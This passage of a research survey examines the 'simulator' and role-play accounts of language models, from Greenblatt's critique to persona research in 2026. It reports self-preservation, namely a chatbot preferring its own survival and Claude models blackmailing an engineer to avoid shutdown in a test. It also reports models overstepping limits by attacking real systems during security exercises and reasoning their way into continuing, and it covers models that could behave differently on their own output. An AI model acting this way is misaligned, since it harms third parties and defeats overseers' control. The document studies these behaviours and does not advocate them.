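A commenter replied that a system might pursue whatever goal its current context supplies without having a fixed goal across contexts, and that only a fixed goal is obviously dangerous. Gillen doubted that this arrangement would last, because someone who ignored free money every Tuesday would regret it on Wednesday and try to change. The analogy works best for a system that remembers its past and can alter itself. A base model that starts afresh with each prompt has no record of its earlier behavior to correct. But a system that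 does months of research would need some kind of memory, so Gillen's worry applies to the systems the hopeful argument was about.

Greenblatt (2023) raises two other difficulties in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*. The first is that a model's output doesn't correspond to one simulated world. Greenblatt's example is a news story that opens with the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. Based on a few quick samples, a GPT model assigned a probability of about 90% to the story coming from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Even after many more sentences, which of the newspaper's writers wrote it, and when, couldn't be determined from the text. The model's next-token probabilities average over all of these possibilities. This is the superposition of authors again, and Greenblatt thinks janus understood it, but the word "simulation" makes it easy to forget.

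The second difficulty matters more for safety, because a model can predict very well and still write text that no person would. Greenblatt imagines adding to the vocabulary a marker that never occurs in human text. At every step the model gives this marker a probability of 1%, and it scales down all other probabilities to make room. The cost in training is tiny:

extra penalty per token = −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01

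When the model writes its own text, however, the chance that the marker appears somewhere in 1,000 tokens is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

The marker distinguishes the model's own output from human text. Because no training text contains the marker, training doesn't penalize anything the model does after it appears. The model could behave like an ordinary simulator on all human text and entirely differently on its own output.

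Greenblatt also describes a case with no extra penalty, in which each text opens with a code computed from the random passage that follows. The formula is easy to check but practically impossible to reverse. A person can choose the passage first and then compute the code, but a model writing from left to right has to produce the code first and will almost certainly get it wrong. The model can then check the code, find the mismatch, and conclude that it wrote the text itself.

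Nobody has shown that a real model hides behavior in this way, and a perfect predictor couldn't, because its own text would be statistically identical to human text. Greenblatt suspects that the repetitive loops base models fall into are a harmless form of the same gap, but isn't sure. Still, the examples show that a very low prediction penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will simulate people faithfully when it writes by itself.

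Later writers mostly stopped treating "simulator" and "agent" as mutually exclusive. In *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (2025), part of their series *Simulators vs Agents*, Petillo, Herrington and colleagues treat the two as different ways of thinking about the same system. An agent might use an internal simulation of the world to plan, or a simulator might produce agents because its text is full of people with plans. The writers expect a simulator to produce many characters with separate goals and an agent to keep one coherent goal, a difference that researchers should be able to measure.

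In their account, an AI may behave safely because it is simulating a character that behaves safely. However, the same model could also simulate a dangerous or deceptive character, and a harmful plan would affect people in much the same way whether it came from the model or the character.

The argument in *Simulators* also applies to fewer systems than it did in 2022. It depended on training that never scores text the model itself has written. Reinforcement learning does score such text, and developers now use it on nearly all the assistants people talk to. How it affects a model's characters is a question for research on dialogue agents.

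### Cyborgism

In February 2023 Nicholas Kees and janus published "Cyborgism", a proposal for using language models in alignment research without turning them into agents. AI companies were planning to delegate more and more of this research to automated assistants. janus had earlier written that full automation was more dangerous than close cooperation between researchers and models, and less useful in the short term. Under the proposal, a person sets the goals, provides the long-term judgment, and uses a base model to generate many possible continuations, including strange ones. The person then selects, edits and redirects them, typically in a branching interface such as Loom.

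Kees and janus acknowledged that this could backfire. A tool that helps people think about alignment will probably also help people who want to build more powerful AI, and there are many more of them. Keeping the tools private would reduce this risk, but fewer alignment researchers would benefit.

There is also some doubt about who is in control. If a researcher picks one of eight continuations, each 100 tokens long, the choice contributes at most three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. If each token involves about two bits of chance, the sampling contributes about 200 bits. But 20 such choices in a row select one of 8²⁰ paths, or about a billion billion, so the researcher can still steer the text a great deal. Whether the result reflects the researcher's judgment depends on how good the eight options are and how carefully the researcher reads them. A tired researcher who always takes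 the most exciting continuation contributes little. Testers of the 2021 writing tool had already drifted into picking from the model's output when editing was difficult.

The preference for base models rests on the claim that post-training makes a model's output less varied, which other researchers have since tested. If seven of the eight continuations tell the same story, the researcher has little to choose from. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared base models with post-trained versions on tasks that call for unpredictability. The post-trained models favored 7 when asked for random numbers, and some became almost completely predictable in games such as rock-paper-scissors. Their poems were more pleasant but less original than those of the base models. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

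This supports the cyborgists' choice for brainstorming and fiction, though producing a random number or an original poem is very different from producing a good idea about alignment. Some of the lost variety can also be recovered. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced much of the loss to a tendency among the people who rate answers for post-training to prefer familiar-sounding text. They made post-trained models' creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by changing only the wording of their requests. A researcher who wants varied ideas may therefore do better with a strong post-trained model than with an older base model that produces more variety but has less knowledge.

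By late 2024, people discussing *Simulators* had moved on to experimenting with post-trained models that could act on a computer. That year Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's assistant, wrote a comment under the post while a person supervised it. A LessWrong moderator rejected the comment because it looked machine-written, and Claude sent the moderator messages disputing the decision. The moderator approved the comment about a week later, after the supervisor vouched for how it had been made. According to the supervisor, Claude ran only under active supervision and kept working until it ended its turn or the supervisor interrupted it. The supervisor mostly watched and could step in, rather than choosing each continuation as "Cyborgism" had proposed.

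## Dialogue agents as role players, 2023–2026

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to its Bing search engine, and users reported that it threatened them or declared its love. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, the May preprint of their *Nature* paper, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggested describing such behavior as the chatbot playing a character who believes and wants things. Avoiding words like "believes" and "wants" makes for clumsy prose, but taking them literally exaggerates how much the system resembles a person.

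They write about dialogue agents, which are language models set up to take turns in conversation. A program puts hidden text before the user's first message, describing the agent's character and usually including some sample dialogue. If the character is a helpful assistant, the model continues the text with what a helpful assistant would probably write, much as it would with a memetic proxy. But the conversation also becomes part of the description, so a user can change the agent's role, even by accident. If the conversation turns romantic, the agent may start to play a rejected lover, because its training text contains many love triangles.

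### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues think a dialogue agent is less like an actor who studies a character before going on stage than an improviser who finds out who the character is while playing it. In their more exact version, which borrows from janus's *Simulators*, the agent maintains a superposition of simulacra instead of playing a single character. This superposition is a distribution over all the characters that still fit the conversation, and it narrows as the conversation goes on.

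They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. They argue that a dialogue agent gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without choosing an object at the start. If the user learns that the object is alive, has four legs and is smaller than a cat, and then gives up, the agent may name a hamster. If the user regenerates that reply, the agent may name a lizard, which fits equally well. An agent that had settled on a hamster would name it every time.

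In a footnote, they allow for an easy exception, in which the agent writes its choice in a monologue hidden from the user, or in coded form in the visible conversation. Many newer models write hidden reasoning before they reply. But Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning between turns, so a word chosen there is lost before the next guess. They found the problem in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and solved it by giving an agent a private memory that lasted between turns.

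Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent can't keep a secret consistently if its replies depend only on the visible conversation. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the user guesses the letter T. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret, but the agent has the same information in both cases, so it can't be sure of replying correctly in both. The proof assumes that either word could be the secret. An agent would need no memory if it always picked "cat", or if it worked out the same word from the opening message on every turn.

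An experiment by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, suggests that several older models did not keep to a secret choice during a guessing game. The researchers asked each model to secretly choose one of ten numbers or ten named things. After every answer, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which item the model had chosen, so that the question would not affect the main game. They turned off random sampling for most of the models.

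Nearly every game contained at least one change of target. GPT-4o's target changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% of turns with named things, yet GPT-4o never contradicted its earlier answers. The superposition account predicts this combination. DeepSeek-V3.1 fits the account less well, because it contradicted itself in 81% of the number games. The targets did not change when the researchers wrote them into the conversation.

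### Three kinds of falsehood

A person who says something false may be lying, mistaken, or making it up without much thought. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a dialogue agent has no beliefs or intentions of its own, so only making things up applies to it literally. But the agent can play a character who is mistaken or who lies, and they argue that an observer can tell the three cases apart.

If the user keeps regenerating the reply, an agent that makes up an answer will give many different ones, while an agent that speaks "in good faith" will keep giving the same one. Their example is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. It consistently names France, the 2018 winners, when asked for the current champions, as a well-informed person would have done at the time.

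Sebastian Farquhar, whom they thank in the preprint, later worked with colleagues on a method of this kind. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar and colleagues sampled several answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(m) · log p(m)

Here p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. If ten answers all mean "Paris", the entropy is 0, even if the wording differs. If five answers name one city, three name another and two name a third, the entropy is about 1.03, using natural logarithms.

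The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Post-training also makes low entropy harder to interpret. West and Potts found that post-trained models favored 7 when asked for random numbers, so a model can repeat an answer even when it has no information to support it. A made-up answer would then look like one given in good faith.

A lie may also stay the same when the user regenerates the answer, so Shanahan and colleagues propose a different test for "deliberate" falsehood. They imagine an agent prompted to cheat car buyers. Buyer A knows only the car's mileage and buyer B knows only its age, so a dishonest dealer can be expected to lie to A about the age and to B about the mileage. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can compare the answers and expose the deception.

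This test works only when the lie has to change with the listener, so a dealer who told everyone the same lie about the brakes would pass. *Lying to Win* (2026) addresses this problem in a version of 20 questions by having the model record its chosen object on every turn, in a field separate from its reply. Researchers can then compare the model's replies to the other player with that record.

### Self-preservation as a role

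Bing's chatbot reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, it would "probably choose my own". Shanahan and colleagues trace such remarks to the training text. Most characters who say "I" in that text are people, and people don't want to die. The text also includes science fiction in which an AI attacks humans to protect itself, as in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films.

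They also ask what such a character would try to save. The answer is fairly clear for a human, who has a body, but an AI character might want to protect the servers it runs on, every running copy of the program, or just the current conversation. The training text and the conversation would determine which.

If fiction is part of the cause, changing the training text should change the behavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that differed in how it described AI. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in short scenarios, such as making a successor AI loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action. For the "matched" scenarios, the researchers had written related documents and added them to the training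 text of two of the models.

| Training text | Matched scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices, which supports the 2023 explanation. Adding bad examples had little effect, and none on the other scenarios. Since random guessing would score 50%, the 45% and 51% are weak evidence of a tendency to misbehave. After all four models had the same post-training, the one trained on good examples still did best, but the one trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. So a model doesn't simply copy the AI behavior described in its training data.

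Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied older Claude models that sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, but in the scenario the AI acted on its own with software tools. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. In a related scenario, a model misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

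Training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This fits the role-play explanation but doesn't prove that role play caused the blackmail. Training a model to advise users on their ethical dilemmas also cut misbehavior, to about zero in a set of similar tests, although the AI itself wasn't in danger in the training conversations.

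### Played actions with real effects

Shanahan and colleagues warned readers to take little comfort from the idea that an agent is only playing a role. If the agent can send email or use a bank account, a victim loses the same money whether or not it is role-playing.

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents that bear on this warning. Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them, and they broke into real organizations' systems. In July, Anthropic reported that the models had apparently believed these systems were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) because the explanation had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

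Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran it from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it could see. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they barely changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the exercise allowed it. An internal research model stopped when it realized that its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it kept going.

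Role play is a good description of how these incidents began, since the prompts set up a fictional break-in and asked the models to carry it out. It doesn't explain why Mythos 5 continued, because someone playing a role would stop to check if they suspected that the break-in was real.

The investigation also included a test similar to the car dealer test. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original to judge that the systems were real. When questioned about the incident, the model admitted possible harm more readily if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

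A deceptive character's answers would vary with the audience in this way. But Anthropic describes the main problem as biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no attempt by the model to hide what it had done. This resembles people talking themselves into something, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of falsehood.

### The assistant as a trained character

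Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. They said it was unclear how far their account applied after reinforcement learning, when the distinction between simulator and simulacra might begin to break down. This is a large reservation because today's assistants are trained with reinforcement learning.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the distinction mostly still holds. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite the 2023 paper among several earlier versions of the idea.

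Some of their best evidence comes from training with unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if training changes the character, since someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious. When the requests in training explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared, although the code was essentially the same.

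In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three models. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its internal activity for each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the activity of the default assistant. This gave them a direction that measures how much the model is behaving like its usual assistant. When they shifted the activity of two base models along this direction, the models wrote more often as helpful people such as therapists and consultants. The Assistant therefore seems to come partly from human characters the models learned before post-training.

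In simulated conversations, coding and editing kept the models close to the assistant end of the axis. Emotional conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness moved them away from it, and models far from that end were more likely to answer harmful questions. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona. In two of the models, keeping activity along the axis within the assistant's normal range cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the persona, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

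A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on its position a turn earlier. A persona that has drifted can apparently come back when the user asks for help with a spreadsheet, so the superposition doesn't always keep narrowing as it does in 20 questions, where an answer rules out objects for the rest of the game.

The best evidence that post-training blurs the line comes from Marks and colleagues' own experiment. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that offered two tasks, one that Claude likes and one that is harmful, and left the choice to a coin toss. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to finish it. In one version, it wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The base model mostly gave the two results about equal probability. A pure simulator should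 not have favored the task Claude prefers, because it was writing the user's words.

They suggest several explanations. The Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. The model may also have learned to expect events to generally turn out the way the Assistant would like.

Marks and colleagues also consider a hypothetical model that switches between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who knows and lies, or switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case no character lies, but the user is still misled, and studying the characters' honesty wouldn't reveal the problem. They don't know how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains.

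### Whether played beliefs are real

Shanahan and colleagues describe a dialogue agent as "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath. This complicates the word "role". An actor playing Macbeth doesn't want the Scottish crown, and the actor's own desires, such as doing the job well, explain the performance. If a dialogue agent has no desires of its own to contrast with the ones it plays, it is less clear what makes those merely played.

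Some philosophers have defended a more literal reading. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism, the theory that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behavior. By that standard, an assistant that reliably acts as if it wants to help is a serious candidate for wanting to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers more cautiously says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behavior can be interpreted as believing something, which leaves open whether the system is conscious.

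Shanahan had already moved partly in this direction. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) accepts that talk of beliefs, goals and intentions becomes more legitimate as developers extend what conversational agents can do. In some narrow settings there is "little to distinguish role play from authenticity". But Shanahan still treats an agent's professed desire for self-preservation as mere role play.

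The interpretationist standard supports attributing some states more than others. GPT-4o's secret number changed so often that attributing a belief about the number to the model would predict very little. Sonnet 4.5's preference between tasks is a much better candidate for a desire, because it predicted what the model would write even when the Assistant wasn't speaking.
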